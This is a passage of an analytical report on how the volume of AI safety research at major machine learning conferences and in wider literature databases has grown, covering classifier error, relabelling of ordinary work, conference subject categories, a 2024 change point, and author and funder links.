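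A constant rate of false positives makes growth look slower than it was, because it inflates the early counts proportionally more. If one in every 500 papers is wrongly labelled as safety, the effect is trivial when safety makes up 8 percent of a conference, but it doubles the count when safety makes up 0.2 percent. Among the Tracker's 2,701 papers for 2019, about five of the ten labelled safety would be mistakes. At this error rate, the true share would have grown more than 42-fold, while the measured share grew only about 21-fold.

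Errors that change over time can instead exaggerate growth. Both full counts used recent models to apply definitions written in the mid-2020s to papers from 2019 or 2020, when researchers described the same problems in different words. If the classifier found half of the safety papers at first and 90 percent later, with no false positives, a true rise from 0.6 to 9 percent (15-fold) would appear as a rise from 0.3 to 8.1 percent (27-fold). Neither study reports its error rate by year, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

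These errors have much less effect on recent shares. In the first example, the measured share at the end is within a percentage point of the true share. If the true share in 2026 were 4 percent, the Tracker's figure of 8.3 percent would have to include hundreds of papers wrongly counted as safety research.

### Relabelling ordinary work

Authors can also change the count by describing ordinary work as safety research. Funders pay for safety, and a paper on making chatbots follow instructions may seem more important if its abstract calls the problem alignment. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts can do little to detect this. The motivation gate may even favour such papers, since a paper passes if it presents safety as one of its main goals. Silva and Oduro say their figures describe what researchers in each field choose to emphasise.

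The best-known evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) derived a single measure of general capability from the scores of dozens of open language models on ordinary benchmarks, then checked whether scores on safety benchmarks rose and fell with it. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanies the paper. On those benchmarks, a team could build a more capable model and report the higher score as progress on safety, the practice for which the paper is named.

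The result shows that relabelling would be easy, but not that it is common. Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, and a high correlation with capability is not evidence of why an author chose one. Some harms become rarer as models improve, so a benchmark that measures them will track capability even if nobody has relabelled anything. The study also gives no trend over time, so it cannot show whether relabelling contributed to the jump in 2024. The paper appeared in NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which Silva and Oduro excluded from their count.

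Silva and Oduro provide weaker evidence that the label has spread to less alarming work. About 37 percent of their safety abstracts describe no harm, and only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, the topics closest to the catastrophes that motivate much of the field. But more than a third of the papers are about interpretability, and a study of a model's internal computations can matter for safety without describing a harm.

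The Tracker counted 999 safety papers among those accepted at ICML and ICLR in 2026. If safety had kept its 2023 share, there would have been about 183. Relabelling could therefore explain all the growth since 2023 only if about 816 of the 999 papers were ordinary research under a new name, and none of the evidence so far points to relabelling on that scale.

Researchers can also understate the safety motive for their work. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, explains in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that he and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post gives that risk as the reason for pursuing many of the same research areas. Some early conference papers may have left out similar motives. If researchers stated these motives more openly as the subject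 became respectable, a classifier would record growth in safety research even if the amount of it had not changed.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ran into this problem when it tried to count papers by motive. It collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society fundamentally. One of its curators called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and said he would probably leave them out if he were classifying them again. He thought the work was good but would have appeared even if nobody were doing research because of transformative AI. Excluding papers on that basis would come close to measuring what field-building added, but it would require guessing whether each paper would have been written anyway, and titles and abstracts contain almost no evidence about that.

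## Counts from wider literature databases and annual reports

Studies of the wider literature find tens of thousands of safety papers, compared with hundreds in the counts at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These studies also use broader definitions, so their totals include much work that the conference counts would exclude. Several of them date the start of the growth to the mid-2010s.

### ETO's estimate

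The largest count comes from ETO's Research Almanac, an online dashboard on research in AI and other technologies. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew 312 percent over that period. Safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gives about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315 percent and the same 2 percent share of AI research.

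ETO counts an article as safety research if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. A method that keeps an image classifier accurate on unfamiliar data qualifies, and so does a study of how to train the people who use an AI system. ETO usually excludes research agendas, so it would probably leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

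To apply this definition to the whole literature, ETO trained a classifier in three steps:

1. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank behind ETO, labelled a set of articles by hand.
2. ETO wrote simple rules that guess from a keyword or another clue whether an article is about safety. It kept the rules with a precision of at least 74 percent and used them to label a larger set roughly.
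3. It trained the classifier on the rough labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

ETO mentions the year of publication as one of the clues its classifier uses. If the classifier treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, it may sort individual papers well but could also add some artificial growth to the count. ETO also warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

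### Fourfold growth at two percent

Growth of 312 percent means yearly output rose to 4.12 times its starting level. The share hardly seems to change because AI research as a whole also grew, and because ETO's 2 percent figure combines six years.

ETO's *The state of global AI research* has the figures needed to separate these effects for 2017 to 2022. Researchers published about 1.2 million AI articles in that period, and yearly output grew 121 percent, or 2.21-fold. Safety output grew 4.15-fold, so safety's share of a single year's articles must have grown 1.88-fold (4.15 ÷ 2.21). If both literatures grew at a steady rate, the yearly figures would look roughly like this:

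| | 2017 | 2022 | Growth | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 130,000 | 287,000 | × 2.21 | 1,200,000 |
| Safety articles | 2,200 | 9,100 | × 4.15 | 30,000 |
| Safety share | 1.7% | 3.2% | × 1.88 | 2.5% |

The share nearly doubles, but the six-year figure doesn't show the increase. ETO's rounded totals give 2.5 percent, slightly above the 2 percent it reports. The news site Semafor covered ETO's first edition under a headline about how little safety research there was, which is a fair reading of the 2 percent but doesn't indicate whether the share was rising or falling.

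The Safety Research Tracker's data show the same effect. Safety papers made up 1.9 percent of accepted papers from 2019 to 2024 (585 of 31,566), but 4.2 percent in 2024 alone.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* updates the period covered to 2019–2024. The Almanac's country table lists 11,829 safety articles from American organizations, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The matching table for all AI research lists 459,932 articles from Chinese organizations, 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.8 million worldwide. Safety articles would then make up about 3 percent of AI research. These totals are approximate because the percentages are rounded and some articles list no author affiliations.

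The rise from 2 to 3 percent may not be real, because ETO changed its database between editions. The previous edition attributed 30 percent of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, to American organizations. The new edition counts fewer, even though it reports that American safety output grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. Replacing 2018 with the much more productive 2024 should have raised the American total, so the drop almost certainly comes from the revised data.

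Comparisons within the latest edition are more reliable. Nine countries appear in both the safety table and the table for all AI research, and safety research grew faster in all nine. It grew 66 percent in the United States, compared with 35 percent for all AI research, and 365 percent in China, compared with 119 percent. Safety's share of AI research therefore rose in each country, whatever its exact level.

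Research on large language models grew even faster. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on them from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886 percent. Of the ten countries that produce the most safety research, only India increased its safety output by a larger percentage.

ETO describes an especially big jump in safety articles in 2023, a year before the jump at the three conferences. Publication delay could explain part of the gap. CSET's database included preprints when the center described it in 2022, and authors often post a preprint months before a conference accepts the paper.

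### Growth since the mid-2010s

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations to find safety research. CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters according to the citations that link them, so a cluster can contain relevant papers that use none of the expected keywords. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on three subjects:

- robustness
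- interpretability
- reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one

They took search terms from three documents, including the list of research topics for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers used one of the terms and at least half were about AI. They then read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and narrowed the list to 13. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and kept the eight in which at least 40 percent of papers seemed relevant.

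| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated relevant papers, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

The reward learning estimates are the least certain. For one of those clusters, the main text gives 81 percent and the appendix 56 percent. Toner and Acharya also suspect that much of this work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

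The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. That year, researchers reported that imperceptibly small changes to an image could make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. Papers on these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, increased slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017. Interpretability also grew quickly in the second half of the decade, with the European Union close behind the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have helped, since some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Reward learning grew more steadily.

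*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was outside these eight clusters, in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI that also included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Its citations evidently linked it more closely to books about superhuman machines than to the technical work on robustness that it called for. This suggests that much of the early growth in robustness research came from the discovery of adversarial examples more than from the safety agenda, though the cluster alone does not show how many robustness papers cited *Concrete Problems*.

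Two literature searches found that growth began at about the same time. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019 on eleven subjects, including explainability and reward hacking. They adjusted each Scopus search until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. They found a marked increase from 2015, to which explainability contributed the most. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off) attracted few papers.

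Many of the papers Juric and colleagues found have little to do with advanced AI. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and the keywords "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems", both older techniques, each appeared on more than 900 papers. Juric and colleagues also acknowledge that growth in the number of journals and conferences may have inflated their trend, because they counted papers without dividing by the size of the field.

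For their systematic review *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and a snowball search from eleven influential papers added another 117. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI.

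The number of papers per year in this set grows from 2016, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. The largest group concerns noisy or unusual data, and the smallest concerns undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this range as evidence that AI safety extends well beyond existential risk. However, they searched for the word "robust", which made it likely that they would find many robustness papers, and a set of 383 hand-picked papers is not a measure of the field's size. The review also ended too early to include the jump in 2024.

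None of these three studies reports safety's share of the literature year by year. The increases in the number of papers that they date to 2015, 2016 and 2017 came during the deep learning boom, when the number of papers on many other AI subjects was also rising.

### Responsible AI papers at six conferences

Stanford HAI's annual AI Index includes a series much closer to the conference counts. It uses keyword searches to count accepted papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The papers come from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, and two smaller conferences on ethics and society, AIES and FAccT. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports 992 such papers for 2023 and 1,278 for 2024. The 2026 edition reports 1,521 for 2025.

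| Year | Responsible AI, six conferences | Of which security and safety | Tracker's safety papers, three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 162 | 9 |
| 2020 | 489 | 168 | 26 |
| 2021 | 644 | 215 | 31 |
| 2022 | 696 | 285 | 48 |
| 2023 | 992 | 276 | 101 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 521 | 370 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 641 | 744 |

Responsible AI papers increased 4.6-fold from 2019 to 2025. The total number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR increased about 4.5-fold, so the growth of the conferences could explain nearly all of this increase. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI made up about 8 percent of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025 and describes this share as flat since 2019.

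The share was flat only on average. According to the 2025 edition, it fell from 13.8 to 9.0 percent at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, while it rose from 3.4 to 8.2 percent at ICML. The two conferences attract similar work, so the topics of their papers are unlikely to have shifted so far in opposite directions within a year. Some of the change probably comes from the keyword search or the underlying data.

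Security and safety papers nearly doubled in 2024, when both full counts also jumped. They increased another 23 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI calls the category the fastest-growing of the four, but its figures show a 33 percent rise for privacy.

The last two columns of the table switch order in 2025, when the keyword search found fewer security and safety papers at six conferences than the Tracker found at three. Part of the reason is that the Index has a separate category for transparency and explainability. Most interpretability papers would belong there, and they make up more than a third of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. The keywords may also miss newer vocabulary. In 2019 the keyword search found 162 papers and the Tracker found nine, probably because most of the early security papers concerned attacks on ordinary classifiers.

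### Denominators and definitions

| Source | Coverage | Definition | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research Tracker | All papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Narrow | 2019–2025 | Share up from 0.3% to 6.1% |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, keyword search | Responsible AI, including privacy and fairness | 2019–2025 | 329 to 1,521 papers; about 8% at general conferences |
| ETO, earlier editions | English-language AI articles | Very broad | 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 | About 30,000, then 45,000 articles; about 2% |
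| ETO, latest Almanac | English-language AI articles | Very broad | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 articles; about 3% (both inferred) |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Mainly the 2010s | 15,197 papers; under 1% |
| Juric and colleagues | Three literature databases | Technical safety, ethics and policy | 1985–2019 | Marked growth from 2015 |
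| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases and a snowball search | Broad, with a stated safety motive | To November 2023 | 383 papers; growth from 2016 |

The denominator explains part of the gap between Toner and Acharya's figure and ETO's. Toner and Acharya divided 15,197 papers by the 1.9 million in all clusters that are mostly about AI, which gives 0.8 percent. ETO's first edition has 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million, or 2.5 percent, about three times as high. ETO's safety total is twice as large, mainly because ETO used a wider definition and because relevant papers were scattered outside the eight clusters. Its AI total is smaller by a factor of about 1.6, purely because the two teams differed in what they counted as AI research and which years they covered.

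Different denominators probably also explain most of the gap between ETO's 3 percent and Stanford HAI's 8 percent, since both use broad definitions. ETO divides by all English-language AI research, about a tenth of which applies AI to medicine. Stanford HAI divides by the papers at a few leading conferences, where research on how models work and fail is more common.

Stanford HAI and the Tracker measured shares at the same three conferences but found very different trends. Stanford HAI's share for responsible AI stayed at around 8 percent, while the Tracker's share for narrowly defined safety rose from 0.3 to 6.1 percent. The denominators are nearly identical, so the difference must come from the definitions and how each team labelled papers. ETO's broad count and Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search also show much slower growth in share than the narrow counts.

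## When the conferences began to treat safety as a subject

NeurIPS added "AI safety" to its list of subjects in 2020, when the three conferences together accepted only 26 safety papers by the Tracker's count. Safety's share of accepted papers jumped in 2024, and researchers probably began most of the work behind that jump in 2023. Studies of the wider literature find that growth began earlier, in 2015 and 2016.

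### The conferences' own labels

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2018) lists many topics under nine headings, from kernel methods to music modelling, but doesn't include safety or alignment. It lists fairness and privacy as applications, alongside game playing and finance. The subject list for NeurIPS (2019) doesn't include safety or alignment either.

The tenth heading in the list of subject areas that NeurIPS (2020) gave authors is "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", which has three entries: AI safety, fairness and privacy. Authors had to choose one primary area and could add secondary ones, which helped the programme chairs find suitable reviewers.

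When NeurIPS added the AI safety heading, its *Call For Papers* (2020) also required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects, and warned that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds. The organizers may therefore have added the heading out of general concern about the social effects of machine learning, with no particular interest in highly capable systems.

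A subject also didn't have to be large to appear on the 2020 list, which had about 160 entries, including "Connectomics" and "Spike Train Generation". The conference's fact sheet, also from NeurIPS (2020), gives totals of 9,467 submissions and 1,898 accepted papers but no breakdown by subject. If safety's share at NeurIPS matched the Tracker's average for the three conferences, about 13 of the accepted papers were about safety. At the conference's 20 percent acceptance rate, that implies about 67 submissions. Safety would then have been about as large as the average entry, which had about 12 accepted papers.

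Later lists made safety less prominent at NeurIPS, while ICLR put alignment in the name of a category:

| Conference | Where safety appears | Grouped with |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 and 2019 | Nowhere | – |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Its own entry under a social heading | Fairness, privacy |
| NeurIPS 2021 | One of four examples under a social heading | Fairness, privacy, interpretability |
| NeurIPS 2023 | One of six examples under a social and economic heading | Fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy, strategic behaviour |
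| ICLR 2023 | An example under societal considerations | Fairness, privacy, interpretability, explainability |
| ICLR 2025 | In the name of an area, with alignment | Fairness, privacy, societal considerations |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Nowhere | – |

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2021) replaced the long list with ten broad topics and a few examples of each. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2023) kept that format and shortened "AI safety" to "safety". NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) has 21 topics, and the closest to safety is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The word "safety" disappeared from the call in a year when safety's share at ICLR and ICML was higher than ever, so a call's wording is a poor guide to the size of a subject.

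The date when safety was first listed as a subject is firm only for NeurIPS. ICLR listed safety by 2023, according to its *The Eleventh International Conference on Learning Representations*, and alignment by 2025. ICML lists safety under "Trustworthy Machine Learning", with causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy and robustness. That grouping is close to the broad definition of safety.

### Authors' choices and later labels

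Counting the papers in these categories would give different totals from the full counts. Authors choose an area when they submit a paper, using that year's list and their own idea of what safety means, whereas the full counts use a language model to apply one recent definition to every year. Authors' choices are better evidence of how researchers saw their work at the time, but the model's labels make the years easier to compare. For example, NeurIPS did not offer AI safety as an area in 2019, so a count of authors' choices would be zero that year whatever the papers were about.

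Authors may also choose a category other than the most accurate one, because the choice affects who reviews the paper and they may prefer the area with the most sympathetic reviewers. A paper on attacking chatbots could reasonably go under either safety or language models, but it can have only one primary area.

A Hugging Face dataset lists ICLR 2025 submissions with the areas their authors chose. One of the highest-rated, *Do I Know This Entity?*, studies how language models internally represent whether they have information about something. It appears under "interpretability and explainable AI", which is separate from the area for alignment and safety. Interpretability makes up 28 percent of the Tracker's safety papers, so a count based on ICLR's safety area would miss many of them.

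The same count would also include papers on fairness and privacy. In the ten-conference data from Silva and Oduro, a category that combined safety and ethics would have been about 90 percent ethics in 2020 and 49 percent in 2025. A rise in submissions to such a category could come from either subject.

Free-form keywords are even less consistent. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of statistics on the conference, counts 488 uses of "Large Language Models" and lists "LLM" as a separate keyword.

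A major advantage of using the primary areas that authors choose is that they cover rejected papers too. A second ICLR 2025 dataset on Hugging Face gives the primary area and outcome of each submission. With several years of such data, researchers could calculate how many papers authors submitted in the safety area and what fraction the conference accepted. This would help show whether safety research grew because authors wrote more about it or because reviewers became more favourable to it, although the figures would cover safety, fairness and privacy combined.

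### A break in 2024

The Tracker's safety share grew by about 29 percent a year from 2020 to 2023:

(1.526% ÷ 0.709%)^(1/3) = 1.29

The share then rose 2.7-fold from 2023 to 2024, and by about 42 percent a year from 2024 to 2026. The Tracker has 370 safety papers for 2024, whereas there would have been about 175 if the share had kept growing at 29 percent a year.

A change-point test checks whether such a jump is more than the usual unevenness of a growing series. A simple version has four steps:

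1. Take the logarithm of each year's share, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.
2. Fit one straight line to all the years and add up the squared distances between the line and the data. This total is the misfit.
3. Fit the line again, but allow it to jump up or down once in a chosen year. Repeat this for each plausible year.
4. Check whether the best jump removes more of the misfit than chance would, allowing for the number of years tried.

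The single line for the Tracker's eight shares rises by about 60 percent a year. The table shows, for each year, how much of the misfit a jump in that year would remove. The last column gives more weight to years with more safety papers, because chance affects small counts more.

| Year of jump | Misfit removed, equal weights | Misfit removed, weighted by number of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58% | 4% |
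| 2022 | 18% | under 1% |
| 2023 | 5% | 16% |
| 2024 | 70% | 92% |
| 2025 | 9% | under 1% |

A jump in 2024 fits best with either set of weights. With equal weights, 2021 is a fairly close second, but the jump there is downward because the 2020 share was unusually high for its time. That share came from only 26 papers, and the apparent drop in 2021 almost disappears in the weighted version. Steady growth of about 40 percent a year, with a single doubling in 2024, fits all eight shares about as well as random variation in the counts would allow.

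Eight points can't support much more than this. A standard significance threshold would be too lenient, because it is meant for a year chosen in advance and the jump in 2024 was obvious before the test. The weights account only for chance variation in the number of papers, not for classifier errors that change over time.

The data also do not show that growth was faster after the jump than before it. The 29 percent figure starts in 2020. Starting in 2019 gives growth of 46 percent a year up to 2023, which is higher than the 42 percent after 2024. The 29 and 46 percent rates differ because of the nine papers of 2019.

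The doubling may also have been less sudden than it looks. From 2020 on, the share changed by yearly factors of 0.9, 1.4, 1.6, 2.7, 1.5 and 1.4. A growth rate that rose over several years and peaked in 2024 would produce much the same figures. Splitting the Tracker's data by its 23 conferences would show the order in which their shares rose, which could narrow down the date of the change.

Silva and Oduro's series jumps in the same year, and they consider the timing consistent with accounts that date the institutional rise of safety to 2023.

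### When researchers began the 2024 papers

A paper accepted in 2024 reflects a decision its authors made months or years earlier. They had to finish the version that reviewers read by the submission deadline.

NeurIPS set its 2023 deadline for 17 May, sent decisions on 21 September and met in December. Its deadlines for 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2026 also fell between early May and early June, so the 2024 deadline was probably in May. *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)* (Wagstaff, 2024) set a January deadline for a July meeting. If ordinary research papers followed a similar schedule a year earlier, authors submitted them around January 2024. ICLR takes papers in the autumn before its spring meeting.

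The length of the research is less certain. The table uses an assumed six months or year of work before the deadline. Its counts of accepted papers at each conference come from Silva and Oduro.

| 2024 conference | Probable deadline | Share of the year's accepted papers | Start, if six months' work | Start, if a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Autumn 2023 | 25% | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2022 |
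| ICML | January 2024 | 29% | July 2023 | January 2023 |
| NeurIPS | May 2024 | 45% | November 2023 | May 2023 |

The average submission date for the 2024 papers, weighted by conference size, is around February 2024. The average project would then have begun in about August 2023 if it took six months, or February 2023 if it took a year, so 2023 is the most likely year for the change in what researchers chose to work on. ETO's much broader count also jumps in 2023, which fits this estimate.

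Papers that were rejected before they were accepted would have an earlier start date. Authors whose paper NeurIPS rejected in September 2023 could have sent it to ICLR that autumn and had it accepted for 2024. They would have finished the first version by May 2023 and might have started in 2022. Resubmission was common enough for NeurIPS to ask authors in 2020 whether another venue had rejected their paper in the previous year. But a team testing existing language models may need only a few weeks, so some NeurIPS 2024 papers could have begun in 2024.

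### From a name to an established area

The dates differ because recognition can mean several things. One is being a named category, which safety became at NeurIPS in 2020 when organizers put it on a list. Another is having enough papers for people in other fields to notice. There is no agreed threshold for this, but 2024 is a reasonable date for safety, which went from one accepted paper in 66 to one in 24 within a year. In 2025 it also overtook ethics at the machine learning and language-processing conferences in Silva and Oduro's data, with 1,255 papers to 836.

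An established area also needs enough experienced researchers to review its papers. The fact sheet from ICLR (2025) lists 18,325 reviewers for 11,603 submissions, or about 1.6 per submission. If safety's share of submissions matched its 6.1 percent share of accepted papers in the Tracker, there were roughly 710 safety submissions, which would have needed roughly 1,100 reviewers at that ratio. Two willing authors from each of the Tracker's 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024 would have been just enough.

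In 2020, the safety field was far from able to supply its own reviewers. With the same workload, the estimated 67 safety submissions to NeurIPS would have needed about 106 reviewers, but the Tracker lists only nine safety papers from the year before. Most of the reviewers must have come from neighbouring subjects or been safety researchers who published elsewhere. By this estimate, the field could not have supplied most of its own reviewers until about 2024 or 2025. Even that may be too early, because many researchers wrote several of the papers and not every author reviews.

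Even with enough potential reviewers, organizers may also fail to match them to the right papers. ICLR added 9,375 reviewers between 2024 and 2025, more than doubling the total, so many of them were probably new to reviewing.

An award at ICLR 2025 also suggests that safety had gained standing. *Announcing the Outstanding Paper Awards at ICLR 2025* (ICLR, 2025) lists *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* as one of three winners from an initial pool of 36. The paper argues that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer. Its four reviewers scored it 10, 8, 10 and 10. A single award is weak evidence about a whole subject, but this paper had to impress both its reviewers and a committee choosing among papers from across machine learning.

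Even so, the area under which the paper was submitted still grouped safety with fairness and privacy. It is unknown whether safety specialists now review most safety papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but not the reviewers' names, so only the organizers could compare reviewers' publication records with the papers they judged.

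## Who writes and who funds the papers

Most of the growth in safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR comes from authors with no recorded connection to a safety organization or safety funder. In the Safety Research Tracker's data, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

### How the Tracker finds a link

Titles and abstracts don't reveal who did the work, so the Tracker's creators searched the full texts of the safety papers, using their own list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. The search had three steps:

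1. Software looked for the names on the list in each paper's opening matter, where authors give their employers, and in the acknowledgments.
2. A language model checked each match and decided whether it was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention.
3. The model chose a lead organization, the one that had presumably led the work.

The second step matters because a paper on attacking ChatGPT may name OpenAI in its abstract even though none of its authors work there. In the third step, a company counts as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind researcher among several university authors is not enough. A fellowship programme such as MATS counts as the host of the work even if it appears only in the acknowledgments.

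The creators retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, but not of 45 ICML papers from 2026, because their titles had changed between the first and final versions. About 600 of the retrieved papers, or 26 percent, had a verified link to a tracked organization, meaning any organization, programme or funder on the list. A single co-author or one line of thanks is enough to count as a link.

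Choosing the papers before looking for links avoids a bias in some earlier collections. The curators of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* found papers partly by asking safety organizations what they had produced. A collection built that way will contain many papers from those organizations, however much other researchers publish.

### Why the two rankings differ

MATS is the lead organization on the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. (MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to the profile of its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd.) Companies rank highest when all affiliations are counted, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

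For example, a doctoral student might write a paper during a MATS fellowship, with help from a university supervisor and a mentor at Anthropic. The paper would count toward MATS in the first ranking and Anthropic in the second. Google DeepMind led only about 40 percent of the papers that list its researchers as authors.

Papers by companies in neighbouring fields often have outside authors too. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found 16,226 language-processing papers with at least one industry author, of which only 1,574 (about a tenth) had industry authors alone. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found that academics were first authors on most joint papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023.

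The ranking of the top three lead organizations is unreliable. Only six papers separate first place from third, and the creators say their classifier was deliberately lenient about naming non-corporate organizations as leads. It listed Mila as the lead on some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Another method is to divide each paper among its authors' employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) does this for generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half a paper. This reduced the universities' total from 6,104 papers to 3,578, and the companies' total from 2,157 to 1,527. The universities lost proportionally more, which suggests that company researchers are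 not always in the minority on joint papers. The result may also reflect the sample, which includes material that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their own websites, much of it probably without outside authors.

### Funding credits

Open Philanthropy is the most frequently credited philanthropic funder. Its name appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are about one in five of the linked papers and one in twenty of all the papers retrieved.

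Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025, so authors finishing papers for the 2026 conferences could have thanked it under either name. The Tracker's creators refer to it only as Open Philanthropy. If their list had only the old name, the search missed any credits under the new one.

The number of credits is also a poor guide to the amount of money. Acknowledgments rarely give a sum, so a small grant for computing time and several years of salary each count as one credit. Indirect funding may not appear at all. For example, a student on a fellowship may thank only the fellowship programme and not the foundation that supports it.

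### Linked papers and the growth since 2019

The number of linked papers has grown a great deal, but the number of other safety papers has grown much faster.

| | 2019 | 2026, without NeurIPS | Growth | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a tracked organization | 5 | 150 | × 30 | 145 (15%) |
| No link found | 4 | 804 | × 201 | 800 (85%) |
| All safety papers retrieved | 9 | 954 | × 106 | 945 |

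The number of linked papers still grew faster than the conferences, so their share of all accepted papers rose from about 0.2 percent in 2019 to 1.3 percent in 2026. If these had been the only safety papers, safety would still have been a small subject in 2026, with about the same share as it actually had in 2022 or 2023.

The 2019 figure of 56 percent is very uncertain, since reclassifying one paper would change it by 11 percentage points. The totals for later years are a better guide. Subtracting 2019 and 2026 from the overall figures leaves roughly 445 linked papers out of 1,320 for 2020 to 2025, or about a third. The 2026 share, 16 percent, is less than half of that.

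The Tracker's creators describe the share as "slightly shrinking", but these totals suggest a steeper and perhaps abrupt fall. If five in nine papers had links until 2023, as in 2019, about 30 percent must have had them in 2024 and 2025 for the totals to add up, and the share would have roughly halved in 2026. Such a sudden drop would be a reason to suspect the 2026 data, which lack NeurIPS and some of the ICML texts.

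Silva and Oduro describe AI safety as an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with overlapping sources of funding. That description fits the people who wrote the 2019 papers better than those who wrote the 2026 papers. In 2026, five out of six safety papers had no recorded link to the organizations one would expect at the centre of such a community.

### Missed links

The creators call their count a lower bound. They searched only the affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments, so they could have missed a mentor thanked in an appendix. They estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations but give no estimate for funding credits.

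The table shows how much such errors could change the result. All but the first row are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Linked papers in 2026 | Part of the increase since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The reported figures are right | 150 of 954 | 15% |
| The search missed 10% of all links in both years | 167 of 954 | 17% |
| It missed 10%, and all 45 unretrieved papers have links | 212 of 999 | 21% |
| It missed half the links in 2026 and none in 2019 | 300 of 954 | 31% |

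For linked papers to account for half the increase, there would have to be about 477 of them in 2026, and the search would have to have missed more than two-thirds of them. Ordinary errors are unlikely to be that large, but an unusual problem with the 2026 texts could cause an error of that size. The anonymous version of a paper that reviewers read omits affiliations and acknowledgments, so any paper that the creators searched in that form would count as unlinked.

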